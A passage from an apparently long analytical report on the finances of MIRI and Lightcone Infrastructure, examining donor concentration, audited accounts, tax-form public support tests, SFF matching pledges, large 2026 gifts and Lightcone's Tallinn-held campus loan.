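The third row is the time-restricted balance in the accounts, except for 2021, when it is calculated by adding back one allowance. MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2024* (2025) doesn't attribute this balance to the anonymous investor, but the amounts make any other source very unlikely. The balance fell by exactly $2.5 million in both 2023 and 2024. At the end of 2024 it was $6,085,297, which is the $5,592,829 that the investor had set aside for 2025 plus the same $492,468 that MIRI apparently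 lost when it sold the tokens. The restriction on the last part then ended on schedule, and MIRI's total restricted funds had fallen to $195,310 by the end of 2025, according to its *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025*.

The token gift made up 97% of MIRI's restricted money at the end of 2024, and AI Impacts accounted for the other 3%. Most of MIRI's reserves, about $9 million, were unrestricted and can't be traced to particular donors, though Buterin's gift and Open Philanthropy's grant are obvious candidates.

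MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024. New contributions equaled 9% of that, and investment income, gains and small sales equaled another 14%. The remaining 76% came from reserves. If MIRI used the full allowance from the token gift, that one donor funded 38% of the year's spending, about four times as much as all new contributions combined, and unrestricted savings covered the other 38%.

This split is partly a bookkeeping convention, since MIRI could just as well claim to have spent its other savings first. A cruder comparison avoids this problem by using MIRI's total net assets, which were $15.24 million at the end of 2024, slightly less than the $15.59 million it had received for the tokens. Without that gift, and with everything else unchanged, MIRI would have used up all its assets during 2024. Without Buterin's gift as well, it would have done so by the end of 2023.

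With less in the bank, MIRI would probably have acted differently, perhaps by holding fundraisers, hiring fewer people or going back to Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that it hadn't needed to raise money partly because it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. The comparison still gives a better idea of who kept MIRI running than the list of gifts for 2024, which doesn't include the most important donor.

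A charity relying on an old gift is also less exposed to its donor's later opinions than one that has to ask the same patron for money every year. MIRI depended on the anonymous investor's past decision, but the investor had already handed over the tokens, and the announced conditions concerned only when MIRI could spend the proceeds. When MIRI shifted from technical research towards communications and policy during those years, it didn't need the donor to approve another payment.

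### Why the auditors don't mention donor concentration

US accounting rules require an organisation to disclose that it relies heavily on one customer, lender or contributor if that reliance exists on the date of the accounts and makes the organisation vulnerable to a severe impact within about a year. The event that would cause the impact must also be at least reasonably possible. Losing a contributor always counts as reasonably possible under the rules, so in practice disclosure depends on how severe the loss would be.

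The audited accounts for 2023 and 2024 contain no such note about MIRI's donors. The only concentration they list is in bank deposits, because MIRI had $8.3 million in cash at the end of 2023 and federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because the rule covers risks in the coming year, and by 2023 MIRI had very little donor income to lose. If every 2024 donor had stopped giving, MIRI would have had to replace 9% of its budget. The auditors calculated that it had $8.7 million available for general use within a year, enough for about 16 months at its 2024 rate of spending. They excluded all that remained of the token gift, which MIRI could spend from 2025. With that included, the money would have lasted about 27 months.

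A charity that depends on one very large past gift can therefore have accounts with no warning about donor concentration. Such a warning would have been more relevant in 2020, when MIRI spent $7.7 million and a single funder had just approved a grant of about that size.

### The published list of contributors

MIRI lists some of its largest supporters on its Transparency and Financials page. They include the anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, a different anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2017, a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and several individuals. The individuals include Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar cryptocurrency systems, and Loren Merritt, who developed a widely used video encoder.

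MIRI still maintains the list. In November 2024, the last entry was Edwin Evans, co-founder of the company Linc Global. A later version adds Richard Schwall, founder of the organisation Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. Both versions refer readers to a separate Top Contributors page for people who have given $5,000 or more and wanted to be acknowledged.

The names alone don't give reliable shares, because donors who prefer privacy can be missing however much they gave, and the entries for McCaleb, Merritt, Evans and Schwall have no amounts. Announced gifts from the anonymous investor, Open Philanthropy and Buterin total at least $29.2 million between 2016 and 2024, or 53% of all contributions, so the top ten donors must have given at least that much. Their actual share could be much higher, depending on what the other seven gave.

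The list also conflicts with the 2021 announcement about the anonymous investor. According to the announcement, the person who gave the MKR tokens had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. The list attributes the 2017 gift to someone else and shows the 2021 donor giving in 2018. Perhaps MIRI confused two anonymous investors, or the two documents refer to different gifts. MIRI's own publications therefore can't reliably establish which anonymous gifts came from the same person. Assigning the 2017 gift to a second person lowers the largest donor's nine-year share only from 31% to 29%.

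Buterin, McCaleb and both anonymous investors made or held money in cryptocurrency, and MIRI has written that such donors gave it substantial support in boom years. MIRI also benefited from selling its MKR soon after receiving it. A crash in cryptocurrency prices could make several of these donors stop giving at once, a risk that the effective number of donors misses because it counts each of them as a separate source of income.

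### Donors on the board

Edwin Evans also chaired MIRI's board from at least 2014 to 2022 and was still a member in 2024, according to the returns on ProPublica. Blake Borgeson has been on the board since 2018 and became its secretary in 2023. Both are among the roughly 50 people MIRI thanked for giving about $5,000 or more to its December 2025 campaign.

MIRI has not published how much either of them has given. Evans is on the list of major supporters, which suggests his total is large by MIRI's standards. The only evidence for Borgeson is that one campaign. Before May 2021, neither can have made a single gift larger than Buterin's.

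MIRI's *Form 990* for 2024 reports five voting board members, three of them independent. Those three are almost certainly Evans, Borgeson and Anna Salamon, the only unpaid members. "Independent" on this form mainly concerns pay and business dealings with the charity, so a director can donate any amount and still qualify. Known donors held two of the board's five votes, and two of the three held by unpaid members.

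## What did MIRI's 2025 fundraiser and the gifts of 2026 change?

MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves, about a third of its net assets at the end of 2021. It tries to keep two years of spending on hand, which meant $16 million at its median budget for 2026. MIRI therefore set a $6 million target for its December campaign, hoping to get $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from a match by SFF. It also set a stretch target of $10 million.

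Donors gave $1,802,437, which was 41% of what MIRI had hoped to get from them but three times its contributions for all of 2024. With the match, the campaign reached 57% of its target, and MIRI still called it the strongest fundraising result in its history.

MIRI's write-up gives two totals, $3,402,437 on the progress counter and $3,409,437 in the text. They differ because the counter rounds the match to $1.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, and using that figure gives the larger total.

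### How the matching pledge worked

In a matching pledge, a funder promises to add money in proportion to other people's gifts, up to a limit. Jaan Tallinn made this one through SFF, whose evaluators, called recommenders, advise him on which applicants to fund. An applicant that wants a pledge chooses a deadline and a matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for every outside dollar. If donors give *D* before the deadline, the rate is *r* and the limit is *L*, then Tallinn pays:

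$$M = \min(rD,\; L)$$

MIRI chose a matching rate of 1 and a deadline of 31 December 2025. At a rate of 0.25, the same $1.8 million from donors would have brought in about $450,000 in matching funds.

A matching pledge is riskier for a charity than an ordinary grant because it depends on other people's donations, but SFF gives more weight to applicants who accept one, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains. Its algorithm first calculates what each applicant would receive without matching and how much the recommenders value that funding. It then recalculates the value with the expected outside donations included, and divides the second value by the first to get a multiplier that raises the applicant's priority in the final allocation. Part of MIRI's $1,607,000 may therefore have been a reward for agreeing to raise money elsewhere,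 but SFF's list of grants doesn't include the multipliers.

Only two entries on that list are larger than MIRI's, and nobody had a larger pledge. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares were among the twelve recommenders that year. Their panel accounted for $46,000 of MIRI's recommendation, and a separate panel of three people for the other 97%, although recommenders could discuss applications with each other.

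The $1,607,000 consisted of a $1,392,000 pledge and a $215,000 "speculation grant", an early award that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes before a round finishes. It's unclear whether MIRI could have kept the $215,000 if donors had given nothing. MIRI told donors that the whole grant depended on their gifts, and SFF reports that $880,000 of the round's speculation grants depended on matching. SFF doesn't identify the recipients, but MIRI was probably one of them. The table shows what SFF would have paid in each case if the campaign had stopped early.

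| If donations had stopped | Total from donors | SFF's payment if all of it needed matching | SFF's payment if $215,000 was guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first gift | $0 | $0 | $215,000 |
| After 24 December | $514,853 | $514,853 | $729,853 |
| After 30 December | $1,220,010 | $1,220,010 | $1,435,010 |
| At the actual end | $1,802,437 | $1,607,000 | $1,607,000 |

So MIRI would have received a partial match even if it had fallen short of the limit, as long as the payment was at least $10,000. If all of SFF's money required matching gifts, the gifts MIRI recorded for the last day secured about $387,000 of it.

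The margin may have been very thin. Under SFF's default rules, a donation qualifies only if it reaches the charity by the deadline. MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million, before adding money that arrived in early 2026. If the full $1,607,000 needed matching, MIRI either barely passed the limit or relied on SFF to accept some late cheques.

It is unclear whether the match made people give more. MIRI wrote that many donors rallied at the end to secure it, and 71% of the money came on or after 25 December. But the campaign closed on 31 December, which was also the deadline for US donors to make gifts they could deduct on their 2025 taxes, so many might have waited until then anyway.

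Visible dollar-for-dollar matching can also discourage donors, according to Xue (Jane) Tan's study of ten years of campaigns on Goteo, a crowdfunding site for civic projects. The study, described in SMU's *Real-Time Giving Together* (2026), also found that matches tied to a goal can work better. MIRI's campaign had both a visible match and a large group of previous supporters, so Goteo is an imperfect guide to what its donors would have done.

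### Were the 350 donors small?

MIRI says the $1.8 million came from "small donors", apparently meaning everyone except SFF and the two people who gave much more in 2026. About 350 donors gave a mean of about $5,150 each. Around 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more, a large gift for most public appeals.

If "small" means under $5,000, the other 300 donors gave at most $1.5 million in total, so the top 50 gave at least the remaining $302,000, or 17% of the money. MIRI's figures for new and returning donors imply a considerably higher minimum.

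| | Returning donors | New donors | All donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 155 | 195 | 350 |
| Share of the money | 62% | 38% | 100% |
| Amount | $1,117,500 | $684,900 | $1,802,400 |
| Mean gift | $7,210 | $3,510 | $5,150 |

Returning donors gave too much for all of them to have been small. If *a* of the top 50 were returning donors, then 155 − *a* returning donors gave less than $5,000 each. The larger returning donors must have given the rest:

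$$1{,}117{,}500 - 5{,}000\,(155 - a) = 342{,}500 + 5{,}000a$$

The other 50 − *a* large donors were new, and they gave at least $5,000 each. Adding the two amounts removes *a*:

$$342{,}500 + 5{,}000a + 5{,}000\,(50 - a) = 592{,}500$$

The top 50 therefore gave at least about $590,000, or 33%, and MIRI's figures set no useful upper limit. Their share would be that low only if every small returning donor had given almost $5,000, so it was probably much higher. The top 50 gave 83% if the 300 smaller donors averaged $1,000 each, and 95% if they averaged $300.

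MIRI published 18 names from this group of about 50, without amounts. The match doesn't show that these were small donors either, because SFF also counts gifts from foundations, companies and wealthy philanthropists as outside donations.

The number of donors is uncertain too, because MIRI counts everyone who gave anonymously as a single donor. If 20 people gave anonymously, the campaign had about 369 donors instead of 350, and the mean gift was about $4,900. The 33% minimum could also be too high if several small anonymous gifts add up to a single entry of more than $5,000 that falls outside MIRI's top 50.

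Before the campaign, MIRI wrote that it didn't know how many past funders would support its new strategy. At least some did, since returning donors gave most of the money. But MIRI hasn't published how many past donors could have returned, so a retention rate can't be calculated from the 155 who did. Some of the 195 "new" donors may also have given anonymously before.

### Two gifts in early 2026

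In January 2026, an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. By MIRI's first count, it was slightly less than $2.8 million short of its $6 million target, so the gift took it past that target. Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Together, the two gifts were nearly four times as large as the amount raised by the campaign and its match.

MIRI attributes the $10 million to Moskovitz himself, without mentioning Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. That wording suggests he made the decision personally, but it doesn't show where the money came from. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimates that Moskovitz has a personal fortune of $11 billion and Good Ventures has about $10 billion, with more of the couple's money in donor-advised funds. MIRI could have thanked him by name for a gift from any of these. If Good Ventures paid, the grant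 should eventually appear on the foundation's tax return, because private foundations must list their grants publicly.

The source of the money could greatly affect MIRI's public support percentage. Schedule A for 2026 will cover 2022 to 2026. The contributions already reported for 2022 to 2024, plus the campaign, its match and the two large gifts, come to about $19.7 million. If Moskovitz, Tallinn and the anonymous donor all count as private donors, MIRI's public support would be about 32%, just below the one-third threshold. If Moskovitz used a donor-advised fund, it would be about 81%. These estimates leave out investment income and any other gifts in 2025 and 2026. MIRI might also exclude the largest gifts as unusual grants.

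MIRI's announcement doesn't quote Moskovitz or mention any conditions on his gift. His support wasn't obvious in advance, because in Effective Altruism Forum comments from 2024 or earlier he had criticised rationalist norms and written that he could control whether he would "fuel" norms he disliked. Those comments were about a community's culture, so he could still hold the same view while supporting MIRI's campaign for a halt to the AI race.

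### The effective number of donors

Adding everything up, MIRI received about $16.3 million from the campaign, the match and the two later gifts. Moskovitz gave 61%, the anonymous donor 18%, Tallinn (through SFF) 10%, and the 350 campaign donors 11%. If those 350 all gave the same amount, the effective number of donors is:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.613^2 + 0.178^2 + 0.099^2 + 0.111^2/350} \approx 2.40$$

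If one person gave the whole $1.8 million, the last term is 0.111² and the result is 2.33. The difference is small, so the uncertainty about "small" donors hardly matters here. Both figures assume that the anonymous donor is not anyone else on the list.

The uncertainty mattered much more before the two large gifts:

| | Campaign and match | With the anonymous gift | With Moskovitz's gift too |
|---|---|---|---|
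| Total | $3.41M | $6.31M | $16.31M |
| Tallinn's share | 47% | 25% | 10% |
| Anonymous donor's share | – | 46% | 18% |
| Moskovitz's share | – | – | 61% |
| Campaign donors' share | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| Effective number if the 350 gave equally | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Effective number if one person gave their total | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The campaign on its own was probably less concentrated than MIRI's income in the years of its biggest gifts, although Tallinn supplied almost half the money. With Moskovitz's gift included, the figures closely resemble those for 2021, when the largest donor gave 62% and the effective number of donors was between 2.2 and 2.4. For 2026 alone, Moskovitz gave 78% of the total from the two announced gifts, but other donations during the year will reduce his share of MIRI's total income.

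Half of another SFF grant also goes through MIRI, for a project called the Eisenstat Research Program. That $296,500 wasn't part of the campaign, but including it would raise Tallinn's share from 10% to 11%.

Counting Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, Moskovitz's gift probably also made him MIRI's largest donor to date. He and his grantmaker have given at least $17.7 million, compared with about $17.1 million from the anonymous cryptocurrency investor. The investor could still be ahead if they also made gifts that MIRI hasn't publicly attributed, perhaps including the $2.9 million.

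The effective number of donors understates the influence of the 350 people who gave in December, because it counts Tallinn's match as an independent decision. They gave 11% of the $16.3 million, but SFF's matching payment also depended on their gifts. If all $1,607,000 of it did, they determined whether 21% of the money arrived. That is still a small part of the total, and the 350 donors had to decide separately, whereas Moskovitz could decide on 61% alone.

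### How long the money could last

With $10 million in reserves and $16.3 million in new money, MIRI would have about $26.3 million. That would last 3.3 years at its median budget for 2026, or about 2.6 years at $10 million a year, which is near the upper end of its projections. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled, which implies that it started with a little over $8 million.

Without Moskovitz's gift, the total would have been $16.3 million, almost exactly the two-year reserve that MIRI wanted. The anonymous donor therefore solved the problem that led to the campaign, while Moskovitz paid for more than another year of work. Though large for MIRI, his $10 million was less than 2% of the more than $600 million that Forbes India reports he and Tuna gave away in fiscal 2025.

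The two gifts also changed how MIRI could spend its time, since it had expected to devote much of 2026 to fundraising after missing its target. Before the campaign, it was unsure, partly because of money, whether it could add one or two people to its communications team or many more. It now expects to hire with much more confidence. If the December donors gave the same amount every year, they would cover 23% of an $8 million budget, or 43% with a match of the same size.

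MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its late-June newsletter, introduces a daily AI news service and says the donations will support "bigger, bolder plans". It asks readers to review a documentary and contact their political representatives about a halt to AI development, but doesn't ask for money or announce another December campaign.

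## Where does Lightcone's money come from?

Lightcone Infrastructure's own tax returns cover only a small part of its history. The charity reported $1,572,534 of contributions and $818,217 of expenses for 2024, according to the copy of its return on Siviq, which republishes tax filings. A year later, its venue alone cost $3.6 million to run. The 2024 figures are low because most of the organisation was still inside its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and a separate company, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, held the campus.

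Even Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's leader, formally worked for CFAR. He took no salary for most of 2024, and CFAR billed the new charity $3,000 for part of his December pay. He was the charity's only voting board member until January 2025, when Matthew Gray and Daniel Kokotajlo joined.

Grants made up 40% of the charity's expenses in 2024: $170,000 for research in Europe and $158,765 to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC. Customers paid it $5,000. It ended the year with $648,048 in cash and $33,084 in debts, so neither the campus nor the loan that paid for it was on its balance sheet. Someone who read only this return would mistake Lightcone for a small research funder with almost no debt.

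The return has little information about donors. One grant of $54,060 was for a workshop on using computer hardware to enforce rules about AI. Two gifts of publicly traded securities came to $190,217, or 12% of all contributions. Siviq's copy of Schedule B, the list of donors, has "RESTRICTED" in every field, as MIRI's does. Lightcone's list should be longer than MIRI's, because charities that qualify the way Lightcone does can't use the 2% threshold and must list everyone who gave at least $5,000.

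### A different public support test

Lightcone claims public charity status under section 509(a)(2) of the tax code, which suits charities that earn money from their work. More than a third of such a charity's support must come from gifts, membership fees and sales related to its charitable purpose, and no more than a third can come from investments and unrelated business income. Income from events at its Lighthaven campus can therefore count toward the required third, as long as hosting them counts as part of Lightcone's charitable purpose.

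The public support percentage is:

$$P = \frac{G + R - D - X}{T}$$

*G* is gifts, *R* is receipts from related activities, and *T* is total support. *D* is everything that came from "disqualified persons", who include the charity's managers, their families and its substantial contributors. A substantial contributor is someone who has given more than $5,000 and more than 2% of all contributions since the charity began. Other public charities, including most sponsors of donor-advised funds, generally don't count as substantial contributors. For each other customer, *X* includes whatever they paid in a year above the greater of $5,000 or 1% of that year's support.

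This test is stricter about large donors than MIRI's, because none of a substantial contributor's giving counts as public support, not even the first 2%. If the charity has filled in the form correctly, no private donor can have given more than *D*, so *D* helps measure concentration.

The limit on how much of one customer's payments counts as public support could also matter. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid about $1.2 million of the venue's 2025 revenue, more than a third. If Lightcone's total support that year was $6.3 million, roughly its gifts plus its venue income, only about $63,000 of the MATS money would count. MATS is now moving its summer programme to its own space. Losing that programme will cost Lightcone more revenue in 2026 than losing most donors would, although Habryka expects higher-paying events to replace it eventually.

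Lightcone doesn't have to pass the public support test yet. It ticked the box for charities in their first five tax years, which don't calculate a public support percentage. Its 2024 figures would give 89.9%. If its first tax year was 2022, when it was formed, its first official percentage should be on its 2027 return. The 2025 return, which should cover far more of the organisation, isn't due until mid-November 2026 if Lightcone takes the usual extension.

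### The $158,765 entry

Lightcone's return lists *D*, the money from disqualified persons (major donors and insiders), as $158,765. That is exactly the amount the charity granted to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, the company that held the campus. *D* should measure money coming in, so whoever prepared the return may have entered the outgoing grant there by mistake.

The match could also be genuine if a major donor gave $158,765 of shares for the campus, and the charity sold them and passed on the proceeds. The other gift of shares would then have been worth $31,452.

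That remainder is suspicious, however, because it equals 2% of everything the charity had ever received, assuming that the $50 it held at the start of 2024 was an earlier gift:

$$0.02 \times (1{,}572{,}534 + 50) \approx 31{,}452$$

MIRI's test asks for the part of a donor's giving above 2%, whereas Lightcone's asks for all of it. If one person made both gifts of shares and the preparer used the wrong rule, the result would be:

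$$190{,}217 - 31{,}452 = 158{,}765$$

In that case, the correct entry would have been at least $190,217, and it would equal the grant to the LLC only by coincidence. The first two explanations require a different coincidence, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is correct.

The entry may be wrong, so it doesn't establish that Lightcone had a broad base of donors. If *D* was $158,765, the other $1.41 million came from public charities or from private donors who each gave no more than about $31,450. If none of it came from public charities, there were at least 45 such donors. But SFF recommended $513,500 for Lightcone in 2024. If Jaan Tallinn paid even half of that directly to the new charity during the year, his gift alone was larger than *D*. The entry could still be right if the money went to CFAR, arrived in 2025 or came from a donor-advised fund.

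### Lightcone's years inside CFAR

CFAR is a nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Its yearly totals, from ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, include both the workshops and Lightcone:

| Year | Contributions | Rental income | Expenses | Liabilities at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.40M | – | $2.17M | $1.01M |
| 2020 | $1.62M | – | $1.97M | $0.94M |
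| 2021 | $4.36M | – | $3.65M | $1.15M |
| 2022 | $11.15M | $0.02M | $10.16M | $21.36M |
| 2023 | $8.49M | $0.46M | $9.41M | $23.60M |

The Center for Applied Rationality's (CFAR's) *Form 990* for 2022 lists two amounts for programme spending, $8,968,694 and $957,491. The larger is almost certainly for what the return calls the "Lightcone project", which included LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a research centre, and the smaller for workshops. If so, Lightcone accounted for about 90% of CFAR's programme spending that year.

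But the form doesn't divide contributions by programme, and Schedules A and B combine everyone who gave to CFAR, whether they wanted to pay for workshops or for LessWrong. A charity may raise and spend money in different proportions across its programmes, so applying the 90% to contributions, which would give Lightcone around $10 million in 2022, may not be accurate.

CFAR's Schedule A does put a limit on the largest private donor to the two organisations combined. CFAR used the same test as MIRI, and its schedule includes all its contributions from 2018 to 2022, with no gap like MIRI's missing $20 million. Total support was $22,828,560, which gives a cap of $456,571, and the excess over the cap was $4,907,998. The most that any one capped donor can have given is:

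$$456{,}571 + 4{,}907{,}998 = 5{,}364{,}569$$

That is 24% of five-year contributions. CFAR's public support percentage fell from 88.54% on its 2021 return to 75.94% for 2022, which suggests that large private donors supplied much of the new money. As with MIRI, a public charity could have given more than any of these donors without affecting the excess.

The $8.5 million that CFAR received in 2023 is harder to explain. That year, Habryka told potential donors that Lightcone had spent $10.5 million over the previous twelve months, including $6.25 million on renovating the campus, and expected to need about $3 million for the next twelve. CFAR's other programme had cost about $1 million in 2022. CFAR's 2023 tax return doesn't show who gave the money or which programme it was for.

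### The end of Open Philanthropy and FTX money

Lightcone's main early funders were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), SFF and the FTX Future Fund. If each had paid through a single private donor, their combined giving from 2018 to 2022 could have been at most about $6.3 million, based on the CFAR schedule (three times the per-donor cap, plus the excess). That is 28% of what CFAR and Lightcone raised over those years. Lightcone was by far the larger of the two by 2022, so some of the funders' money probably came through public charities instead.

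Open Philanthropy and Lightcone explain the end of the grants slightly differently. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of them at Open Philanthropy, wrote that its main funder, Good Ventures, had decided to leave this broad area of work. Open Philanthropy therefore never decided whether to keep supporting Lightcone, and Rose wasn't sure what it would have concluded. Habryka attributes the end of the grants to political and reputational constraints on the funders, and thinks Coefficient Giving still has some kind of blacklist that includes Lightcone.

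In neither account did Lightcone lose funding because of the quality of its work. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, LessWrong cost an estimated $46 per unit of weighted impact, compared with $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Rose considered LessWrong valuable but suspected that extra money would achieve less there than at many other organisations. So there was a case for smaller grants even without concerns about reputation. But Lightcone lost access to the money because of the funders' decision, rather than a new evaluation of its work.

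The FTX money created a debt as well as a gap in the budget. The exchange's bankruptcy estate sued CFAR to recover what FTX had given. According to the complaint, CFAR and the FTX Foundation talked throughout 2022 about buying the hotel as a retreat centre for effective altruists. Lightcone's company completed the purchase on about 4 November, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

Lightcone later settled with the estate. Another large funder, Tallinn, provided $1.7 million towards the cost together with the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, a company that works mainly for him. A table of gifts for 2022 would include FTX's money as income despite the later settlement.

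### SFF grants and the settlement

SFF recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone in 2025, up from $513,500 in 2024. The 2025 figure includes a $650,000 matching pledge. Lightcone could expect less new money than the recommendations suggest, because the $1.7 million for the settlement was partly an advance on future donations. Tallinn plans to pay only half of what SFF and similar programmes recommend until he has withheld $1.29 million.

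This is why the match for Lightcone's 2026 budget had unusual terms. Lightcone had applied for a match of 25 cents for every dollar from other donors, which would have reached $650,000 once they gave $2.6 million. With half withheld, the match was 12.5 cents per dollar, up to $325,000.

If the arrangement applied to both years' recommendations and Lightcone earned the whole match, Tallinn would have withheld $912,250. Lightcone would then be about $378,000 away from receiving the recommended amounts in full. Habryka wrote that meeting the fundraising target would bring Lightcone very close to that point.

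Counting the $1.7 million as Tallinn's gift in the year he provided it, plus only what he paid on later recommendations, would put his support at about $2.6 million under the same assumptions. Adding up the two recommendations alone would give $1.8 million. Adding the advance to the full recommendations would count $912,250 twice.

SFF's conflict-of-interest rules can also reduce what Lightcone gets. The rules are strict and many of SFF's recommenders are friends with Lightcone's staff, so historically about half of them have recused themselves from evaluating it. The recusals make favouritism less likely, but they leave fewer people able to recommend money for Lightcone. Lightcone also helped build the software that SFF uses to allocate grants.

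### The largest donor's share

The records allow only rough estimates for individual years, and none at all for 2023.

| Year | Contributions | Largest donor that can be estimated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.15M to CFAR, including Lightcone | One capped private donor, at most $5.36M | At most 48% |
| 2023 | $8.49M to CFAR, including Lightcone | None | Unknown |
| 2024 | $1.57M to the new charity | Tallinn, through SFF, $256,750 to $513,500 | 16% to 33% |
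| 2025 | About $3.1M to Lightcone | Tallinn, through SFF, $330,500 to $661,000 | 11% to 21% |

The 2022 figure would be that high only if the donor had given its entire five-year total in one year. For 2024 and 2025, the low estimates assume that Tallinn withheld half of what SFF recommended, and the high ones assume that he paid it in full. The 2024 row also assumes that the whole grant went to the new charity and arrived before the end of the year. The 2025 row leaves out donations to the outside projects that Lightcone sponsors and the matching pledge, which belongs to the campaign for the next year's budget.

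The timing of the 2024 grant could change the results considerably. If it arrived in 2025, Tallinn's share for that year would be 19% to 38%. SFF provided money in mid-2025, when Lightcone was trying to make a late interest payment, but Habryka hasn't said which recommendation it came from.

Someone else may also have given more than Tallinn. The EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, made a grant in 2025, but Lightcone's fundraising post doesn't give its size. Habryka doubts that the fund will give again under its new leadership. He has also listed Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, both major donors to MIRI, among people who have given to Lightcone or strongly recommended it, but he didn't say which each of them did.

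If Tallinn was the largest donor in 2025 and gave 21%, the effective number of donors was between 4.7 and 22. Gifts to Lightcone would then have been less concentrated than the money MIRI raised from its 2025 campaign and the large gifts that followed, which had an effective number of about 2.4. But Tallinn also has financial ties to Lightcone beyond his gifts.

### The loan on the campus

The hotel cost $16.5 million, and Lightcone borrowed $20 million to buy and renovate it. The FTX estate's complaint names the lender as Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company that Tallinn owns. Habryka has written that a Tallinn-owned company holds all the equity in Lighthaven and that the details are "a bit messy".

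According to a June 2026 LessWrong post, Lightcone Infrastructure owns Lighthaven LLC, which owns the property, and an unnamed philanthropist holds a $20 million interest-only mortgage at 5%. Habryka may have used "equity", which usually means ownership, to mean that the debt is worth about as much as the campus. That reading fits CFAR's finances at the end of 2022, when it valued all its land, buildings and equipment at $21.4 million after depreciation and had a single liability of $20.9 million.

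At 5%, the interest is $1 million a year. The loan is interest-only, so these payments don't reduce the $20 million Lightcone owes. If Lightcone defaulted, Slimrock could take the property. The complaint also mentions an assignment of rents, which normally lets a lender collect a property's rental income after a default. For Lightcone, this could include much of what customers pay for Lighthaven.

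Tallinn's terms seem generous. When Lightcone considered borrowing against a neighbouring property worth about $1 million, it expected to pay around $70,000 a year in interest. That is about 7% on a loan for the property's full value, and a higher rate on a smaller loan. At 7%, the campus loan would cost Lightcone another $400,000 a year, more than the low estimate of Tallinn's 2025 gifts. The comparison is rough because commercial lenders dislike lending to nonprofits, and the two loans would have started in different years.

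Lightcone also postponed one of the $1 million interest payments for a year, a delay worth about $50,000 at the loan's rate. A table of donations wouldn't include the delay or the discount on the interest rate, because Form 990 counts neither as a contribution.

In 2025, Lightcone paid the lender, Tallinn's company, $2 million, including the late payment. If Tallinn gave Lightcone between $330,500 and $661,000 that year, Lightcone paid his company at least $1.3 million more than he gave. Other people's gifts therefore helped pay a debt to one of Lightcone's largest supporters. This doesn't mean that he was profiting from its donors, because the interest compensated him for the use of $20 million that he could have invested elsewhere.

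Gifts and loans also carry different risks. A donor can stop giving but can't normally reclaim past gifts. A lender can demand payment when the borrower is short of money, or allow more time, as Tallinn did. Because Tallinn is also a donor, Lightcone could lose both his grants and his leniency as a lender if they disagreed. In late 2025, Habryka warned that Lightcone would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. In a sale, the lender would normally be repaid before Lightcone received anything.

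If Tallinn instead cancelled the loan, Lightcone would normally record the $20 million as a contribution. The cancelled debt would make up 87% of that year's contributions if other gifts came to $3.1 million. Measured donor concentration would rise sharply, even though Lightcone would no longer owe its largest creditor $1 million a year in interest.

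## How many people give to Lightcone, and how much?

Besides Tallinn and the institutions, Lightcone has several hundred donors. Habryka puts the number at about 600 for the appeal that opened in late 2024, which raised just over $2 million. For the next appeal, a year later, the only public count is on the donation platform Every.org, which lists 69 "supporters" and a total of $1.46 million. By these counts, the mean gift would be about $3,300 for the first appeal and $21,100 for the second. A sixfold increase in one year is unlikely, so the two counts probably measure different things.

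### Three public appeals

| | 2023 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the year | About $3M | About $3M | About $2M, with a target of $3M |
| Raised | Unknown | Just over $2M | $1.46M on Every.org |
| Donors | Unknown | About 600 | 69 "supporters" |
| Mean gift | Unknown | About $3,300 | $21,100 if 69 people gave it all |
| Largest gift reported by its donor | Unknown | $100,000 | $100,000 |
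| Source of the total and count | – | Habryka | Every.org |

The 2023 appeal, *Lightcone Infrastructure is looking for funding*, came after FTX collapsed. Lightcone talked to CFAR and then chose to warn prospective donors that it might have to return money FTX had given it. Lightcone doesn't seem to have published a total or a donor count for this appeal.

Lightcone also had a large institutional funder that year. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes two grants totalling $2,960,000 over two years. Of this, $2,590,000 was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. The average of $1.48 million a year was about half of what Lightcone expected to need.

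By late 2024 that support was ending. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* asked for about $3 million and said that Lightcone Infrastructure needed a broader community of donors more than in any previous year. The campaign fell almost $1 million short, roughly the amount of the interest payment Lightcone had postponed.

One donor reported giving $100,000 to this campaign, or about 5% of the total. Without that donor, the mean was still about $3,200. The gifts included shares in private companies, which Lightcone hadn't sold a year later, so the total may depend partly on how Lightcone valued them.

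In the campaign that opened in December 2025, Lightcone expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million, needed $2 million to continue as before, and hoped for $3 million. It doesn't appear to have published a final total. The Every.org fundraiser stood at $1,457,155 in June 2026, and the later copy on Lightcone Infrastructure's page showed $1,458,355 on 25 August, only $1,200 more.

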